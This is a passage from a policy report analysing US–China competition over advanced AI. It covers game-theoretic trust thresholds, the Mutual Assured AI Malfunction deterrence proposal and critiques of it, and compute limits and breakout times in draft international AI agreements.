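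This is close to the deterrence model, since it assumes that the Chinese leadership would exploit an advantage and will bargain seriously only from a weaker position. A Chinese planner would see that the same lead could let the United States finish a banned training run before it was detected. A study cited by Anthropic estimates that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In the worked example, 100,000 chips needed 289 days to finish the banned run. With eleven times as many chips, the run would take 26 days, while detection takes 90. China could sign an agreement on those terms only if it trusted the United States a great deal, or if the agreement limited the American stock of chips.

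Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in the race at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite some contrary evidence, including an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

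Public silence is by itself weak evidence that China has no crash programme to build superintelligence. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme through Biopreparat while denying that the programme existed. But Biopreparat could hide inside a pharmaceutical industry, whereas a serious attempt at superintelligence would presumably need an enormous number of the best chips, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that China lacks them. Most likely, Chinese companies want to reach the frontier and the Chinese government wants the economic and military benefits of AI, but nobody has launched a crash programme. However, a shortage of chips would look the same, so China's present restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do with more of them.

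Rendall and colleagues worry most that talk of a race will start one. China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing, and each side would then have evidence for its suspicions. Triolo calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In 2025 he thought that Chinese officials knew of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. If they do think them through, they may reasonably conclude that the United States is less likely to honour an agreement than they had assumed.

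For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues reject a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a lead and then "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. They doubt that Washington would use its lead that way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. They would prefer the United States to do safety research and share it, as it shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing a method of control would also protect the giver, and it would threaten the receiver less than a stock of chips would. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so a government might still hesitate to share them.

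### Would a faster race be a safer one?

Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reached opposite conclusions about the speed of AGI development. One of them, Sarah Kreps, starts from Jervis's point that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival's capabilities are for. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, development that was faster and open enough for others to follow would shorten this period. Once AGI arrives, she expects it to help governments forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so misread each other less.

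Her argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Companies would publish test results and enough information about their computing for other governments to track progress. She admits that transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may end up worse off.

Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that the pace itself is the danger, because companies cut corners when they compete. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some but not all of the change.

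Much of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage comes from their forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and nervous wait. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is roughly right, racing could shorten the ambiguous period only a little, and it would take away some of the few months available for safety work.

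The condition about transparency also looks harder to meet than it did in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and it reports that Chinese labs are keeping their best models private too. Such caution may be sensible for a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, but outsiders see less of the frontier as a result. Faster development would also shorten breakout times and make an agreement harder to police.

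### Which game are the two states in?

Whether mistrust could make two cautious governments race depends on their payoffs, which several recent papers have tried to specify. Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then give rivals a reason to attack the leading project, leave little time to learn how to control the result, and give whoever ran the project immense power at home. A state that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

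In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table fits their argument only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row. With these payoffs, the trust threshold is 1/9, or about 11 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the stag hunt at the start of this report. This supports their claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

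The threshold is low because being betrayed is hardly worse than racing together, with a payoff of 0 rather than 1. If the victim's payoff is −10, the threshold rises to 58 per cent, and at −100 it is 93 per cent. The threshold also rises with the lone racer's payoff. If the victim's payoff stays at 0 and the lone racer's goes from 2 to 9, the threshold is 50 per cent, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can defend their numbers by saying that a two-sided race would probably end in war or loss of control, which is about as bad as domination by a rival. A government that expects to survive a two-sided race intact, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, will not accept these numbers.

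They also give an example of how a careful government could still decide to race. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. The United States therefore builds one, but it would hold back if inspectors could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

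Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do so. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this argument. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Kreps and Brundage, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses often look identical and inspecting one would reveal the other. The disagreement is partly about scope, since Katzke and Futerman also think a treaty covering AI in general would fail.

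### When the prize outweighs the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves open which type of game the race is. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One will reach AGI first and collect a larger payoff. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

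Suppose the first country gets 10 and the second gets 2, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. Accelerating is then worth an extra 2.4, or 30 per cent of the 8-point difference. If the shared cost is 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, each accelerates only if it expects the other to, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

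In the second case, their payoffs give a trust threshold equal to the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. With a gain of 2.4 and a cost of 3, a country needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. With the same gain, it needs to be 50 per cent sure at a cost of 4.8 and 10 per cent sure at a cost of 24.

A compute reserve can lower or raise the gain from cheating, depending on which country holds it. Suppose the country that kept its word can use a reserve to catch up, so that the cheating country comes first only 65 per cent of the time. The gain from cheating falls to 1.2 and, with a shared cost of 3, the threshold falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If the cheating country has the reserve instead, and comes first 95 per cent of the time, the gain is 3.6. That exceeds the shared cost, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

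In the model, one reckless country creates the whole danger, so a second adds nothing. Trust matters because a country whose rival is already accelerating benefits from accelerating too and makes nothing worse. If each accelerating country instead added half of the shared cost, there would be no coordination game and trust would not matter. Each country would accelerate regardless of what the other did if half the cost were less than 2.4, and hold back regardless if it were more. Abraham and colleagues mention that a change of this kind would alter the game. Splitting the cost may be the more realistic assumption if the main fear is accidents, since two careless projects can have more accidents than one.

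In another version of the model, development continues in rounds until AGI arrives, and the countries earn ordinary commercial returns in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 3, at which the risk outweighs the prize, and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, restraint fails once accelerating alone earns more than about 0.07 extra per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold is 0.6. When AGI seems distant, small profits accumulate over many rounds and can outweigh the danger at the end. Companies' earnings could therefore draw governments into a race even when those governments agree about the danger.

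If two countries can react to each other's past choices, each may hold back because the other threatens to respond to cheating by accelerating permanently. This requires that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, that both countries do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration, and that each can detect the other's cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, is gloomier. It also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would give both the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse,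 misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation. Repetition helps in one RAND model and hurts in the other, so it would be unwise to count on repeated dealings alone to sustain an agreement.

### Four outcomes and an assumed 15 per cent

Roussel and colleagues modelled a moratorium on superintelligence directly. Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on four variables:

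- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far a small lead can guarantee victory

Depending on their values, the two states end up in one of four situations.

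| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear losing control so much that racing gains them nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's advantage exceeds fear of losing control |

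Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. These answers concern AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should measure only the danger that racing adds to a cautious programme. The 15 per cent is therefore a judgement, and a reasonable person could choose a much lower figure.

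Their paper includes the formulas, so readers can test how much the choice matters. The table assumes two equally capable states. Its last two columns show what multiple of the value of a safe win the cost of losing control must exceed for each kind of pause to become rational.

| Assumptions | A joint pause can hold | Each state pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent risk, winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
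| The same, with 5 per cent risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The same, with 30 per cent risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 15 per cent risk, with uncertainty doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 15 per cent risk, with the winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two states will both race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust situation, and above 8.9 both pause. The Trust range is wide, so for many plausible beliefs the outcome would depend on whether the states trust each other.

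The row for 30 per cent looks odd because a more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier and a lone pause much harder. This happens because the model uses one number for both risk and speed, so a state that skimps on safety takes a larger risk and moves proportionally faster. If racing kept the speed gain of the first row but carried a risk of only 5 per cent, a joint pause would need a cost of 6.8. At a risk of 1 per cent, it would need about 38. Whether a pause serves a state's interest thus depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders believe racing to be and how much time they think safety work takes.

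The model also bears on Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would help. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It will then pause on its own once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.4, compared with 8.9 for equal states. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a paused leader, and it will keep racing until the harm reaches 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the states are in Subversion, and a leader that paused would be relying on the laggard's failure. A joint pause at this gap therefore requires a harm of 3.6, compared with 1.6 between equals. The American lead might make Washington more willing to stop and Beijing less willing.

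A pause in this model differs from the ban in the worked example because two pausing states still develop superintelligence eventually, with full safety. One of them still wins, and the other may get nothing. A permanent ban would remove the prize as well as the danger, so the laggard would probably prefer it to a pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control, which would bring a stable moratorium nearer. They cite the safety institutes that several governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the researchers, published the poll. The paper's evidence of government action comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. Since then the Trump administration has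 dismissed calls for a slowdown and cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate, so American voters and policy may be moving in different directions.

A change of mind in one government would not be enough to secure joint restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and they name this as a limitation. If, in their model, the United States puts the shared cost at 3, China puts it at 2, and the gain from accelerating is 2.4, China accelerates whatever the United States does. The United States would have kept to joint restraint, but it accelerates too because it expects China to. The new dialogue could help if it brought the two assessments closer together. But each government benefits if the other becomes more frightened of AI and slows down, so neither has much reason to believe the other's warnings. Test results and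 incident reports that both sides can check would be more persuasive.

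## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that cannot trust its rival's promises about AI could threaten to sabotage whatever the rival builds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a strategy based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

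A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. They would therefore have strong reasons to disable the project before it succeeded, and they probably could, since frontier AI projects have weak security and depend on very large data centres and a fragile supply of chips. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it doesn't make one. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter from Hendrycks's centre, the threat alone could be enough to deter such a bid.

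MAIM applies the deterrence model to AI, but removes a step. A government usually has to judge whether its rival is expansionist before deciding to be firm. Under MAIM it doesn't, because no state could safely let another have sole control of superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That is surely right, but the threat of sabotage could also frighten a security-seeking state that was never going to try to gain such control.

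### What the threat depends on

For MAIM to work, rivals have to see a bid coming, recognise it as a bid, be able to stop it, and keep the resulting conflict limited. Critics have questioned all four conditions.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to see a rival's progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that if AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about visibility, but bad information does more harm to a strategy that relies on well-timed attacks than to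 one that does not.

The main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. A company could reach that point gradually. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, warns of "salami-slicing", in which the leader expands its computing and training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

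Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But both governments would recognise a failed power grid, while they might disagree about when AI had taken over a company's research, so one could cross the other's line without knowing it. Delaney suggests that small attacks could show where the line is. This would work only if the victim understood why it was being attacked.

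Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that even a credible threat would deter. They argued that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage. Abecassis also thought that a determined rival would not lose enough from sabotage to be deterred. If a successful bid is worth 10 to B and has a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage, the bid is worth 2 and halting is worth nothing, so B bids. But if B also has commercial AI worth 3, which it would keep by halting and lose to sabotage, halting is worth 3 and bidding is worth 2.6 (a fifth of 13), so B halts. The threat is therefore likely to work better if it spares ordinary AI businesses that stay below the line.

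In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if a rival bids. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM would prevent all bids.

Escalation is the hardest condition to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. To limit escalation, they want states to agree on a ladder in which mild interference comes before anything severe. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that a victim may be unable to tell who sabotaged it, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of sabotage deters states even when the saboteur can't be traced. That may be true of deterring a bid for AI dominance,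 but a victim that can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong state.

Delaney later estimated the chances of each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He saw about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he saw a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he saw a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. The same estimates give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's judgements, but by them a dangerous confrontation is two-thirds as likely as the intended outcome.

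### Hardened and hidden data centres

MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the ABM Treaty, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to each other's retaliation. They warn that hardening data centres against attack, or even rumours of hardening, could alarm a rival. Soviet premier Kosygin saw nothing provocative in missile defences, and the owner of a hardened data centre might see its protection the same way.

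Suppose B runs only commercial AI but fears that A will mistake it for a bid. B could put its chips underground, spread them over many sites or keep their location secret. Each measure would make sabotage less likely to succeed, but would protect a real bid equally well. A compute reserve at a separate site raises the same problem, since B could use it to recover from sabotage or to start a banned run.

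Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which hardened its projects despite warnings and mild sabotage would give "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a security seeker might also harden its projects, because sabotage would give it good reason to be afraid. Suppose A's trust in B starts at 0.70, and every expansionist and half of security seekers would harden. Seeing B harden would lower A's trust to 0.54. This is below the threshold of 2/3 in the payoff table, but B would still be more likely than not to be a security seeker.

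Preparing for sabotage also alarms the other side. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which summarises the proposal for a general audience, calls for expanding American cyberattack capabilities. A sees these capabilities as a way to deter bids, but B sees that A could use them to shut down B's data centres in any quarrel, including one over Taiwan. B therefore has more reason to harden its data centres, which would make them harder to sabotage and weaken the deterrent.

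Even the choice of a building site can cause this disagreement. AI Safety Newsletter recommends putting data centres away from cities. Delaney explains that saboteurs could then hit them with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. Mueller mentions that a state could instead put likely targets near civilians, which would make an attack look more likely to escalate and may deter the attacker.

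### When a cautious planner attacks first

Suppose, for illustration, that A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B's largest project is a bid for dominance that will succeed unless someone stops it. Its success would do A 100 units of harm. An attack would do A 20 units of harm, mostly through the risk of war, and would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project.

- If A attacks at once, its expected cost is 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 26.
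- If A waits and attacks only when it sees signs of a bid, its expected cost is 0.3 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) = 12.

B is probably not making a bid, so by waiting A would probably avoid a pointless attack. But A would have to notice any bid while an attack could still work.

| What A expects if it waits | Cost of attacking at once | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| It will notice any bid in time | 26 | 12 |
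| It will miss half of bids until too late | 26 | 21 |
| It will miss nine bids in ten until too late | 26 | 28 |
| It will notice any bid, but B will have hardened its data centres so that attacks fail | 26 | 30 |

A planner who weighs probabilities can tolerate quite poor information. A does better by waiting if it expects to notice at least 22 per cent of bids in time. A strict worst-case planner assumes that B is making a bid and that A will miss it. Waiting then means a loss of 100 and attacking a loss of 40, so the planner attacks, however weak the evidence of a bid.

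That planner is pessimistic about B but not about the attack. If A assumed that its attack would also fail, it would expect to lose 120 by attacking and 100 by waiting, so it would wait. Worst-case planning can lead to either choice, depending on which danger the planner has in mind. In a crisis, officials will probably focus more on the danger they have spent years studying than on the chance that their own plan will fail.

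Uncertainty about timing has a similar effect. Suppose an attack takes two months to organise, and A's analysts think B will finish in 2 to 20 months. A worst-case planner has to start organising now, although the middle of the range is 11 months away. If inspectors narrowed the range to 9 to 13 months, the middle would be the same, but the planner could leave seven months for diplomacy before starting. This is a good argument for the transparency and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, whether or not a government accepts the rest of MAIM.

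The last row of the table shows the danger of hardening. Neither B's intentions nor A's knowledge of them has changed, but A attacks because it is about to lose the chance. This is a preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off fighting later. B can foresee this, so if it wants protection, it has a reason to build it secretly. Secrecy makes A more likely to miss a bid, which gives A another reason to attack at once.

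### Would either state attack?

Governments may not act on such calculations. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash and the critique by Wildeford and Delaney. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

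Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, given that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If so, a rival would have the most reason to attack when automated research began.

Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind the United States, learn what it could by espionage, and try to make better use of the technology. Sabotage would then undermine that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a superintelligence built by a private company. But Mueller also cites Burdette and Demelash on the danger that a state that already had AGI might attack its rivals to preserve its advantage.

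Mueller's main point is that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, true or not. The technology's actual pace matters less than how fast they think it is advancing, so a rival could launch a preventive attack on a project that was years from success or would never succeed.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller (again in the volume by Kreps and colleagues) groups the ways of averting preventive attacks into three strategies.

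A state can make an attack on its AI projects look unlikely to succeed by hardening or concealing them, building active defences, or spreading the work over many sites. This protection does not depend on rivals believing a threat, but the state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Mueller notes that protection could extend to striking the rival's forces first, which would risk a major war.

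A state can try to deter sabotage by threatening to punish the attacker. This may require little extra from a major power, which already has the armed forces. But the threat is hard to believe when the attack is small, and hard to carry out when nobody can prove who was responsible. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple a stronger one.

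A state can also reassure its rival, or reward it for not attacking. Mueller's examples include joint development, technology sharing, transparency, and deliberately leaving one's AI infrastructure vulnerable, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Reassurance is slow, because foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. Deliberate vulnerability would be difficult to arrange in the United States because the AI industry is large and mostly privately owned.

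These strategies conflict in places. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He leans towards protection and advises leading states to reduce weaknesses that might invite an attack. He argues that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they should worry a rival less than weapons would. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave AI projects exposed because they fear the projects themselves. A data centre might produce a decisive weapon, and protecting the data centre would then protect the weapon too.

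A state might be able to guard against thieves while remaining vulnerable to sabotage by rival powers. Defences against ordinary criminals, or against thieves who would pass models on to terrorists, need not be strong enough to stop a determined great power. A state could also protect commercial services well while leaving its largest training sites open to inspection. An agreement could specify which sites belong in each group, though any spare chips at the protected sites would remain a hedge.

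An agreement would also change how states see a threat of force. Miles Brundage distinguishes pre-emptive attacks, which happen partly because there are no agreed standards, from the threat of force against a state that has broken well-defined ones. He would start with lesser penalties, such as cutting off access to advanced chips, and make clear what would trigger each response. A security seeker has less reason to fear such a threat, because it knows how to avoid the penalty. This reassurance depends on inspectors being able to tell compliance from cheating, which is harder for AI than for nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

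### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The case for sabotage depends on how bad it would be to lose the AI race. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence. To cancel it, a state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence against them. Either would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance.

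The weaker state would also have many cheap ways to respond. It could add decoys, randomise its moves so that no computer could predict them, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and deliver weapons by routes that avoid missile defences. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could hide missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them. He also notes that North Korea's small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is tiny next to South Korea's or America's.

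Fearon also criticises the habit of assuming that AGI could do anything physics allows. On that assumption, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary, which is where strict worst-case planning leads. Racing to build AGI first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

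If Fearon is right, a rival's lead is less frightening. Suppose A would lose 40 instead of 100 if B gained that lead. In the case where B is hardening its data centres, A would lose 22.4 by attacking at once and 12 by waiting, so it would wait. It would attack only if it were more than 62 per cent sure that B was making a bid, compared with 25 per cent when the loss was 100. A would still lose something, though. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory in some places, for example by helping China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects states to arm further if AGI threatens their nuclear forces.

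Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear attack is unlikely, but he accepts that in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. They therefore disagree mostly about peacetime, when Fearon's argument gives good grounds for not attacking a rival's data centres. His argument would calm a crisis only if leaders on both sides already believed it. Rendall and colleagues also object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Delaney shares Fearon's doubt that even an early superintelligence could disable every warhead, but thinks China would probably still fear an American superintelligence.

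Mueller therefore advises the state that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment. Chinese analysts can also read the statement Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage".

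## Two draft AI agreements and the reserves they allow

The United States and China would have less reason to threaten sabotage if they could inspect each other's data centres. Two groups have drafted detailed agreements that would allow this. One would stop the development of more capable AI, and the other would let it continue under joint supervision. Both agreements would leave each country with a large stock of AI chips, so each would have a reserve whatever its intentions.

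### A halt that leaves the chips running

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

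The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025. Many models trained above that limit are already free to download, so the draft also bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner would have to hand over a report with the code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

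The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any connected set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Each party would have 120 days to locate its chips and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

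Companies could keep their data centres and go on selling access to existing AI models. Each party would therefore keep nearly all its computing power, and Scher and colleagues admit that this could make a breakout fast. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, but they would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues leave the chips in place because they expect that strong inspection and the political will to act would be enough.

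According to the draft's figures, sixteen H100s working at about half their top speed would need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. To estimate how fast a breakout could be, the table applies that rate to larger stocks of chips and to the 10²⁷ FLOP run from the worked example.

| Stock of H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest set allowed outside a declared site | 2 years | 2,000 years |
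| 10,000, about the smallest data centre that intelligence agencies could probably find | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000, a data centre that is hard to hide | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 1.9 million, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 | 9 minutes | 6 days |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its figures imply about 1.2 million more from legal purchases and Chinese factories. No government could use every chip in the country for one run, but a tenth of the total would finish 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

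A party that broke the limit would still be far from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI taking over AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, three to eight years after the draft. They expect substantially superhuman AI to follow within months or a few years. If a halt had frozen the technology when they wrote, a party that openly left the agreement would probably have needed several years to reach superintelligence, however many chips it had. Progress since then has shortened that time.

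Better training methods would let a hidden site reach a given level of ability sooner. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to do so falls by a factor of three each year. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but after three years of such progress it could get the same result in 43 days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI. Inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. This seems feasible to Scher and colleagues because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

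### How the halt's reserves would look to a rival

Under the halt, a reserve of declared chips would reveal little about its owner, because every party with an AI industry would have one. A training programme would be hard to misread, because inspectors from both countries would see the code and could compare it with a list of permitted methods. If one party sped up its work on self-driving cars or medical AI, which the draft encourages, the other could check that the work was what the first party claimed.

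Building more data centres would be harder to interpret. A party that doubled its stock of chips to serve more customers would also halve its breakout time. The draft allows the Executive Council to limit annual chip production, to stop parties from stockpiling for a quick exit. But the council makes such decisions by consensus, so a party that wanted more chips could block the limit. A limit that applied from the first day would be safer, because exceeding it would be a breach.

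The first 120 days are another weak point. A site with 100,000 chips needs 117 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it could just finish one before the register was due. Inspectors would probably arrive much sooner, since the largest data centres could be located in days or weeks. A frightened government might use the same period to hide smaller sets of chips as insurance. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding some, which they think could undermine the whole agreement, so they would have inspectors look for chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

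A government that discovers a forbidden run on its own territory would have to report and stop it, so an honest government could deal with a reckless company without looking like a cheat. For deliberate violations, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the work. Gathering the chips into known sites would make them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as a deterrent. They also accept that the agreement might end. Leaders who suspected a covert project would have to weigh its risk against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing.

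### Plan A and its hidden 1.5 per cent

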